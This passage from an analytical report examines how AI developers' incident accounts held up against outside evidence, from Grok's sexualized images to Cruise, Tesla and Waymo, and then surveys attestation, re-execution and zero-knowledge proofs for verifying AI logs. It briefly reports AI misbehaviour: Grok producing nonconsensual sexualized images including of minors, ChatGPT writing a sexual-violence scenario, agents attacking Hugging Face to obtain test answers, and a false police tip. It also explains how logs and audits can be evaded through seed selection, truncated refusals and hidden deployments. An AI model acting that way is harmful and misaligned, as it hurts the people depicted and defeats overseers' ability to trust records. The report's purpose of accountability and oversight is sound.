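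Who holds the keys is just as important. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while two federal agencies each held half of every key. Critics objected that both agencies answered to the same government that wanted to listen. A researcher found a way around the system the following year, and the government later abandoned it. A court and an independent commissioner would be harder to pressure, but a legislature could still pass a law ordering both to open the chats for a new purpose.

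## How developers' accounts have held up when checked

How much storage and intrusion people should accept depends partly on how often developers' accounts of serious incidents are wrong. Keeping a year of everyone's chats to check those accounts is hard to justify if they are nearly always correct. If they are often wrong, deleting the chats protects users' privacy but also shields developers from scrutiny. The evidence so far comes from a small number of cases in which someone outside the company had information to check its account against.

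Five labels cover the results:

- A false account contains a statement that the evidence contradicts.
- An incomplete account may be true in every word, but it leaves out something that would change a reasonable reader's conclusion.
- A late account is accurate but reaches people after they needed it.
- An uncheckable account depends on evidence that only the developer holds.
- A sound account agrees with evidence from a source the developer doesn't control.

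One account can earn several of these labels, and none of them implies that the company meant to mislead anyone.

### Grok's sexualized images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to it with requests to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Musk and his companies later made three main claims: that Musk knew of no naked images of minors, that X had stopped the abuse in January, and that by March Grok no longer allowed it at all.

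In a January 14 post quoted in Reuters' *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026), Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." Nine days earlier, the European nonprofit AI Forensics had published *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study of 20,000 images that Grok posted around the New Year. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to sort the images and checked 100 of them by hand. About 2 percent of the 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Among these, Bouchaud found 30 images of girls and young women in minimal clothing, some of it transparent. Grok had also complied with a request for a sexually explicit alteration of a teenager's photograph.

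On January 22, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported two larger counts in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, one by their own newspaper, *The New York Times*, and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). The CCDH is a campaign group that Musk's company had sued over earlier research on X. A court had dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending.

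| | Bouchaud | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Period | December 25 to January 1 | January 1 to 7 | December 29 to January 8 |
| What counted | People in minimal clothing | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | 53 percent | At least 41 percent | 65 percent |
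| Estimated total on X | None | 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in 11 days |

The CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample. It multiplied their share of the sample by 4.6 million, the total number of images given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and arrived at about 23,000. Because this estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could put the real number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and misjudged ages could move it further. In X's favor, none of the counts measured consent, and the CCDH treated swimwear as sexual, so the three million sexualized images were not necessarily all illegal.

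Musk's statement covered only nudity and only his own knowledge. What he knew cannot be checked without internal records. The statement was an incomplete account of what Grok was doing with pictures of children.

X made its second claim in mid-January, after it had already limited image generation on the site to paying users. It said that nobody could prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis." Outsiders confirmed much of this. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14, just before the announcement. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also noted that the restrictions did not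 cover Grok's own app and website.

*Grok still produces sexualized images*, in the Irish Examiner, describes tests of Grok by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. The reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, told Grok that the people pictured had not consented, and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January, after Reuters had asked the companies for comment. The fall from 82 to 67 percent could be due to chance. xAI answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies." ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests.

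Reuters reporters also could not always tell from the outside whether a safeguard had worked or the software had malfunctioned. Of the 24 prompts that failed, only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases, Grok gave no response, a generic error or pictures of different people.

X's January statement was therefore mostly accurate about Grok's account on X but incomplete about Grok as a whole. Virginia's attorney general went further in a lawsuit filed on November 23, calling X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading," partly because users could still make such images in the app and on the website, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Outsiders found this gap within about a week because anyone could test Grok by typing a prompt.

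The third claim was the most sweeping. Offlimits, a Dutch organization that fights online abuse, had taken X and xAI to court in Amsterdam. On March 9 the companies categorically denied in writing that Grok still allowed nonconsensual sexual images or child abuse material. At a hearing three days later, xAI's lawyers said strict safeguards had been in place since January 20. But Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* reports that Offlimits had used Grok to make a sexualized video of a real person on the day of the denial. The companies did not dispute Offlimits' statement that Grok had never checked for consent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images*.

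xAI also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for the actions of malicious users, as Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reported. That is a reasonable argument about fault, but it fits badly with a denial that the abuse was still possible. The court ruled for Offlimits on March 26. These were summary proceedings, in which the judges only had to find the continuing abuse plausible, and one video cannot show how often the safeguards failed. It is enough to make a categorical denial false.

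The court threatened penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it also told the companies to confirm to Offlimits in writing how they had complied. Offlimits therefore has to start from another self-report. Months after xAI promised to crack down, *WIRED* found sexualized deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's site. xAI then removed the ones *WIRED* had found, IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

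### What regulators have added on Grok

Regulators can demand records that reporters never see, but most have taken much longer. The UK regulator, Ofcom (2026), said in February that it had contacted X on January 5 and opened its investigation a week later. It then announced tests of X and Grok using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. In an October 14 update, Ofcom said it had used its formal powers to examine how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X's moderators responded. It had still not decided whether X broke the law, and it gave no results from its tests.

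The demands for evidence exposed a fault that the news reports about Grok had missed. In some circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could get past X's age checks and view pornography. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without making a finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

On January 8 the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. A spokesman said the Commission had doubts about X's compliance, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents*. On January 26 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its site, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services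 Act* (2026). The case was still undecided on December 3, four weeks before the preservation order was due to expire.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had already required X to report on its own risks every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that the reports should have covered Grok, though X could argue that it is a separate service. If Vergnolle is right, the reports were incomplete on the product that caused the scandal.

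After a five-month inquiry, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found on June 11 that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards, and that the safeguards were still insufficient. The companies disputed the findings, saying they had removed illegal content and limited what users could do, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). xAI accepted some of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, but the commissioner cannot force the companies to adopt the rest.

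France and California opened investigations in January too. The Virginia lawsuit and a similar one from Oregon rely heavily on journalists' findings, so they have added little evidence about what happened inside the companies. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. That description is hard to accept for the images on X, because AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked and users had not needed to get around any safeguard.

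### The Florida State University chat log

OpenAI's public account of ChatGPT's part in the Florida State University shooting is only a few sentences long. When Florida opened its criminal investigation, the company said ChatGPT had given "factual responses" from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity," according to Reuters' *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI and ChatGPT over deadly shooting*.

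Mother Jones later analyzed a year of chats in which the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages. Ikner has pleaded not guilty.

The log from the final morning fits the first half of OpenAI's statement fairly well. Over nearly three hours, Ikner asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings, and much of what ChatGPT told him could be found in a manual or on a campus website. The second half is harder to judge. After answering one question about his pistol, ChatGPT offered more guidance on handling it. Chatbots end many replies with such offers, which would be harmless in most conversations, but this one came amid questions about mass shootings, and the attack began about three minutes after Ikner's last message.

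"Factual responses" is a poor description of the year as a whole. Four days before the shooting, ChatGPT wrote Ikner a graphic scenario of sexual violence involving a woman he was fixated on. He had told it dozens of times that he was in despair, and a month before the attack he described crashing a vehicle into a gas station and asked about the death tolls of past massacres. OpenAI's description fits other parts of the log better. ChatGPT told him that an attack like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing is never justifiable, and it suggested crisis lines and other help. OpenAI's statement was still incomplete because it described individual answers and left out months of warning signs on one account.

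The log also does not show whether OpenAI's systems flagged Ikner before the attack, and the company has not said. OpenAI says it found his account after learning of the shooting in late April 2025. If so, when its staff debated the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account that June, the company already knew that a suspected mass shooter had used ChatGPT.

### Cruise's reports on its October 2023 crash

Driverless cars offer better evidence than chatbots because a crash happens in public and the car films it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

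Cruise told reporters that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, but did not mention that the car had then dragged the pedestrian. It also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Managers knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. They met regulators that day and planned to play the video rather than describe what it showed. The firm found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly and that Cruise's staff did not tell them about the dragging. It also found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

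California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave a different account of its meeting. The department said Cruise had played only the first part of the video, up to the initial stop, and that it had learned of the rest from another government agency. The department obtained the full video on October 13, eleven days after the crash, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 fine in an agreement that let it avoid a trial. Its statements to the press are better described as incomplete than false.

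The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, which would deter few companies with a valuable product to protect. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. The company halted its driverless service across the country, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the misreporting explains only part of that loss. Still, Cruise is the clearest example of a regulator punishing a company heavily by withdrawing its permission to operate, a power that US regulators do not have over chatbots.

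### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's account failed on whether a record existed. In April 2019 a Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. When lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked Tesla for the data the car had recorded around the moment of impact, Tesla said it did not have them.

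In fact the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. In 2024 specialists working for the plaintiffs recovered the deleted files and signs of the upload from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer later told *The Washington Post* that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not tried to hide anything.

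Tesla's statement was false, whatever the reason for it, and the correction came five years after the crash. A false claim that no record exists can do more damage than a misleading description of one, because people may stop looking. These plaintiffs could continue only because they had the car and its chip, and chatbot users have no equivalent hardware.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. The jury was deciding whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings, so the award was not a penalty for the statement about the data. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new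 trial.

### Accounts that outside evidence supports

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, says its cars crash less often than human drivers. In 2024 it published a comparison with the insurer Swiss Re, based on claims for damage or injury to other people. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Based on Swiss Re's records, human drivers would have had an estimated 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo's figures were 88 and 92 percent lower. Two injury claims is a small number, and chance may have kept it low, but even seven, which is near the highest plausible figure, would be 73 percent below the human one.

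Waymo employees were among the study's authors, and Waymo supplied the mileage. But the company does not control who files a claim. An injured cyclist has a reason to file one whatever Waymo reports, and federal rules also require companies to report many driverless-car crashes to NHTSA. For these reasons, Waymo's figures are sound, at least as an average, but they would not show who caused a particular crash.

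A more specific claim by the same company held up less well. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo said it had updated its software to deal with this, but within weeks the school district's bus cameras recorded more violations. Waymo issued a recall in December. Here too, the evidence came from people who had their own recordings and a reason to review them.

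Several smaller claims have also held up. Philadelphia police found their own copy of the false tip that Anthropic had reported to them, and the lawyers suing OpenAI agree that it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account when it said it did. X's first quarterly figures on how quickly it reviews reports of terrorist and hate content met the targets it had agreed with Ofcom, the UK regulator. The figures come from X, but Ofcom plans to check them against its own tests, which is rare for self-reports.

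### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

The delays in this table run from the developer's statement unless the entry gives another starting point.

| Account | Who obtained the later evidence | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk knew of no naked underage images by Grok | AI Forensics; CCDH | None; the first study was nine days older | Uncheckable on what he knew; incomplete on what Grok made |
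| X had stopped Grok's account from undressing people | AI Forensics; reporters | About a week | Mostly sound for the account; incomplete for Grok |
| Grok no longer allowed such images in March | Offlimits | Same day | False |
| ChatGPT gave the Florida suspect "factual responses" | Prosecutors; reporters | Months for an analysis of the full log | Incomplete |
| OpenAI had found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account | Reporters, through a leak | Seven months | Incomplete |
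| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get test answers | METR and Redwood Research | About a month | Incomplete; wrong about the main motive |
| Cruise's first federal crash report | California officials, tipped off by another agency | 11 days from the crash | False |
| Tesla had no crash data | The plaintiffs' specialists | Five years from the crash | False |
| Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers | Swiss Re, with Waymo | None; published together | Sound as an average |
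| Waymo had fixed its cars' behavior near school buses | Austin's school district | Weeks | False |
| Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip | The police | Days | Sound on the tip itself; late |

People check an account when they already doubt it, so the table overrepresents failures and doesn't show that most self-reports fail. Suppose developers publish 1,000 accounts, of which 50 are false or seriously incomplete. If outsiders check 40 percent of the bad accounts and 2 percent of the good ones, they will examine 20 bad accounts and 19 good ones. About half of the accounts they check will fail, ten times the true rate of 5 percent.

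The selection can also leave out false accounts. Most of the false accounts in the table were contradicted by evidence that the developer did not control, such as the chip in a wrecked car or the cameras on a school bus. A false claim that a chatbot refused a request would therefore rarely appear in a table like this one.

To estimate how often developers' accounts fail when checked, someone would have to choose the accounts before knowing whether anyone disputes them. A regulator could draw 200 at random from all the incident reports developers filed in a year, or take every report if there were fewer. Auditors would compare each claim with the underlying records, using definitions set in advance, and would keep separate counts for claims about outputs, refusals, safeguards and what the company knew. If 20 of the 200 accounts failed, the true rate would probably lie between 7 and 15 percent.

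That sample would still miss the incidents that developers never reported. To find those, the regulator would need to draw a second sample from police files, insurance claims and victims' complaints, identify the incidents that involved an AI system, and count how many of those the developers had reported.

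## Whether a record can be proved complete and tied to the real model

An auditor can check a sample of incident reports against a developer's records, but a match proves little if the relevant conversations were never logged or if a different model wrote the logged answers. Even a tamper-evident log with matching counts can have either fault.

Engineers have three main ways to narrow this gap. With attestation, a chip reports which software is running. With re-execution, an auditor reruns logged requests and compares the answers. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model.

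### Attestation

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the chip computes a hash of the exact software it has loaded, called a measurement, and signs a document containing it. An outsider checks the signature, which traces back to the chip's manufacturer, and compares the measurement with the expected one. The document can also include a random number that the outsider has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old document.

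Suppose a law had required the developer in the courthouse case to use such chips. The service would work roughly like this:

1. The developer gives auditors the source code of the program that runs the chatbot, including the filters and the part that writes the log. The auditors read the code, build the program themselves and note its measurement.
2. The developer encrypts the model's weights, and an outside body holds the key.
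3. When a server starts, its chip measures the program and signs the result. The outside body releases the key only if the measurement matches the one the auditors noted.
4. The program decrypts the weights, checks their hash and begins to accept requests. The approved code writes a log entry before it runs any filter or model, so both of the man's requests leave one.

Researchers have built most of these pieces. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the model starts only after the attestation checks succeed. A loader compares the model's files with hashes fixed in the approved program, and the system ties its connections to one expected log. *EigenAI* (2026) splits the key that decrypts users' requests among several holders, who release their shares only to software that passes attestation.

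Attestation can also identify the model behind an answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the weights once at startup and then signing a statement that links the model, the system prompt, the input and the output. Such a statement would have recorded the changed system prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds the result of a safety test, so a user could see whether the model that answered was the one the auditors had tested.

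The loss of speed is modest but varies with the hardware and software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent in tokens per second on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7 percent for one model and 21.1 percent for another on the same chip. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have some interest in reporting a low figure.

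Model size may be a bigger obstacle than speed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting held in May, concludes that current systems are typically unsuitable for serving the most powerful models at scale, because those models' weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it works correctly. If a flaw in the logging code makes it skip some requests, the chip will still sign the code's measurement. Developers also often change their filters and system prompts. Each change to the approved program produces a new measurement, and auditors who must approve several a week may stop reviewing the changes closely.

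In 2025 several academic teams defeated protections in the main manufacturers' versions of these chips by attaching inexpensive equipment to a server's memory. In some cases they extracted the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a false statement that approved software is running. The manufacturers say they did not design the chips to resist people with physical access. That may satisfy a bank worried about a remote hacker, but it is less reassuring to a victim who distrusts the developer, because the developer or its cloud provider houses the server. Locked enclosures that record any attempt to open them would help, but someone other than the developer would have to inspect them.

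The key-release step has a similar weakness. It stops a thief from running a stolen copy of the encrypted weights. But the developer trained the model and so could have kept an unencrypted copy, and nothing in the procedure rules that out.

### Re-execution

An auditor can also check a logged answer by giving the same model the same request. The auditor needs everything the model received, including the system prompt and earlier conversation, so a log of hashes alone is not enough. They also need the model, which METR did not have for most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

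Even when a developer is honest, rerunning its model may not produce the same answer. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, using numbers that the software generates from a starting number called the seed. If the developer logs the seed, the auditor can reproduce the random choices.

Rounding is harder to reproduce. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model makes billions of such additions, and a server may change their order depending on how many users' requests it is handling together. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter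 and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same request 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

Special software can remove these differences if the auditor uses the same kind of hardware as the developer. Large services use several kinds of hardware, so Karvonen and colleagues measure how far an answer departs from what the named model should have written.

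They don't generate a new answer. The auditor runs the logged answer through the model in a single pass, which is usually several times more efficient than writing it token by token. At each position the model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. The auditor adds a random number *g*, which the seed determines, multiplied by the temperature *T*, a setting that controls how random the choices are. The token with the highest total is the one the auditor expects. If the log contains a different token, the auditor calculates the gap between them:

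gap = (ℓ + *Tg*) for the expected token − (ℓ + *Tg*) for the logged token

If the totals are 9.31 and 9.30, the gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, but a gap of 6 would be hard to explain that way. In the tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from runs known to be genuine.

Most research has tested this kind of method against companies that secretly save money, for instance by running a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one (storing its weights with fewer digits). TOPLOC, a different method, has the company save a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. Hagemann (2025), one of its developers, reports that it made no errors in its tests. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead tests individual requests, with a threshold set so that the estimated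 false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000.

| Method | Change to be detected | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DiFR, from tokens alone | 4-bit quantization | Almost perfect detection within 300 tokens |
| DiFR, from internal calculations | 4-bit quantization | Almost perfect detection with 2 tokens |
| TOPLOC | Changed model, prompt or precision | 100 percent accuracy |
| *IMMACULATE* | A substituted model | Caught in 42 to 99 percent of requests |
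| *IMMACULATE* | 8-bit quantization | Caught in 1.3 to 9.7 percent of requests |

TOPLOC was perfectly accurate in one team's tests, but Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

A worse weakness of TOPLOC for a serious incident is that a fingerprint shows only that the model processed a text, not that the model wrote it. A developer could write a refusal by hand, run it through the real model and save a valid fingerprint. The token-based method should detect this, because an invented refusal would contain tokens that the model would not have produced with that seed. However, the researchers did not test forged refusals, and a refusal may be only 15 tokens long, while their method needs thousands of tokens to detect the subtlest changes.

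The log must also commit the developer to a seed when the request arrives, so that the developer cannot choose one afterward. Suppose the model refuses the courthouse question in one try out of ten. Without that commitment, a developer that wanted to replace an embarrassing answer could try different seeds until the model refused, which would take about ten tries on average. It could then log the refusal with the seed that produced it, and an auditor would find nothing wrong.

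### How many entries an auditor has to rerun

Rerunning a whole log would cost a large share of what it cost to run the service, so auditors take samples. If 1 in 1,000 entries is false and the auditor picks *n* entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This reaches 95 percent when

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

For a service with a billion requests a day, that is a very small sample. But the number rises quickly as false entries become rarer:

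| False entries in the log | Entries to rerun for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |
| Only one in the whole log | 95 percent of the log |

These figures assume that rerunning a false entry always exposes it. If the test catches only 42 percent of false entries, the lowest rate that *IMMACULATE* reports for a substituted model, the auditor must check about 7,130 entries instead of 2,995. If the test also wrongly flags 1 percent of accurate entries, a sample of 2,995 would produce about 30 false alarms and roughly three correct detections.

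*IMMACULATE* allows for false alarms by auditing about 3,000 requests a day and rejecting a service only if more than three results are suspicious. This works well against a company that quantizes its model for everyone, since a 1 percent chance of catching each request would give about 30 suspicious results. But if only 1 in 1,000 entries were false, the sample would contain about three of them, and the service would pass even if the test flagged all three.

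Random samples are therefore likely to catch widespread cheating but likely to miss one altered conversation. After an attack, the auditor should rerun every logged conversation from the suspect's accounts. Random checks are still useful before an attack, because a developer that cannot predict which entries an auditor will choose risks being caught each time it falsifies one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on computers contributed by strangers, used TOPLOC in this way, paying for valid work and penalizing invalid work.

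All these methods except ordinary questioning of the chatbot require at least the auditor to have the model's weights. A regulator with the access allowed by the EU's AI Act could use them, but a victim could not. Without the weights, an outsider can send test questions to a service and compare the answers with those of a reference service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests this approach on 16 models, including cases in which a reseller swaps the model for only some requests. Such testing can expose a dishonest reseller, but it cannot show which model answered one man in June. It also depends on a trustworthy reference, which for a closed model usually means the developer's own service.

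### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without giving anyone the weights. Before any incident, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. To prove that an answer came from those weights, the developer's software repeats the model's calculation, commits to all the intermediate numbers, and then responds to random challenges about them. The verifier needs only the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof.

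A method published by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s shows why random challenges work. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose the developer says that multiplying grid *A* by grid *B* gives grid *C*:

| | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Bottom row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 2), and multiplies *B* by it to get (17, 23). Multiplying *A* by that result gives (63, 143). If the developer is right, multiplying *C* by the original pair must give the same answer, and it does. If the developer had changed the 22 to 23, *C* would give (65, 143) and the check would fail. For large grids this takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and if the verifier picks from a large enough range, a false result almost never passes. Modern proofs extend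 the idea to the whole model and derive the random challenges from hashes, so anyone can check the proof later without talking to the developer.

Two systems published in November 2026 show how fast such proofs have become. Anthropic released FlashProve, which it developed with academic and industry partners and tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main results. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) tested another system on smaller models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

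| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second |
| Proving time compared with ordinary running | 72 times; 94 at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
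| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Covers random choice of tokens | No | Yes |

The ratios in the second row are not strictly comparable because the two teams measured their provers against different ordinary systems. The improvement on earlier work is still clear. VerInf, an older system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

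Proving every request would still be very expensive. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proving a billion such requests each day would cost $64 million a day. Proving one disputed conversation would cost very little, so a developer could keep the inputs and seeds and produce a proof only when an investigator asks for one, provided that the investigator chooses the conversation.

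The main difficulty is that these systems prove a modified model. Both replace the usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which removes the rounding problem. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A developer therefore can't use this method to prove a past chat with its ordinary model, and would have to run the whole-number model for its customers from the start. Solberg has built a service that does this, but the modified Qwen2.5 is somewhat less accurate than the original and picks the same most likely token at only 86.3 percent of positions.

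A valid proof may also cover less than a reader assumes. By default, FlashProve checks a single token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard, and Solberg points out that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Suppose the chatbot had answered the courthouse question with "I can't help with that, but" and then helped. A record that stopped after the first five words could look like a refusal and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs include the rule that decides when a reply ends, so they would expose the cut. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

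*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the whole-number model by letting the developer run its usual software and then proving randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch companies that save money by substituting cheaper models, but it is much too loose for a conversation that may become evidence in a murder trial. Lowering the limit to 10 percent requires about 6.6 times as much proving work, and even that could miss a changed word that matters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) makes the general point that stronger proofs of the chosen pieces don't help if the false piece is not among them.

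A refusal may come from a filter that stopped the request before it reached the model, in which case there is no model run to prove. The developer would then need a separate commitment and proof for the filter, which Song leaves out of the first version of *FlashProve-Next*. The verifier also has to get each commitment from someone who can vouch for it. If the developer supplied the commitment last week, for example, the proof shows only that some model gave the answer.

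### Omitted requests and hidden deployments

None of the three methods does equally well on everything an investigator might ask about:

| | An output | A refusal | An omitted request | A second, hidden deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Approved software produced it, if the chip's keys are safe | Approved software refused, including its filters | Unlikely on the attested servers, unless the logging code has a flaw | Shows nothing |
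| Re-execution | The named model probably wrote it, if the seed was fixed in advance | The same; the auditor can also rerun the filters | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the tokens that the proof covers | The same; a filter needs its own proof | Shows nothing | Shows nothing |

An auditor can rerun or verify only what is in the log, so of these methods, only attestation offers evidence about omitted requests. The official app could strengthen attestation by refusing to display an answer that arrives without a receipt from the log, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. An attacker could avoid this protection by using different software if the developer's servers allowed it.

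A hidden deployment is a second copy of the model running on servers that do not write to the log. The attested servers would still produce valid signatures, and every logged answer would pass a rerun or come with a correct proof, because evidence about the calculations in the log cannot rule out calculations elsewhere. The second copy need not be part of a plot, since developers already run models for business customers whose data they don't keep, and in internal tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

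To rule out a hidden deployment, inspectors must know which computers exist, what they are doing and where their cables lead. Suppose the log accounts for 60 percent of the work a data center's chips could have done in a week, but power meters show that the chips were busy 90 percent of the time. The developer would have to explain the difference. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary says such outside measurements are likely to be harder to manipulate than reports from chips in a building the suspected party controls. The measurements are also coarse, which helps protect trade secrets.

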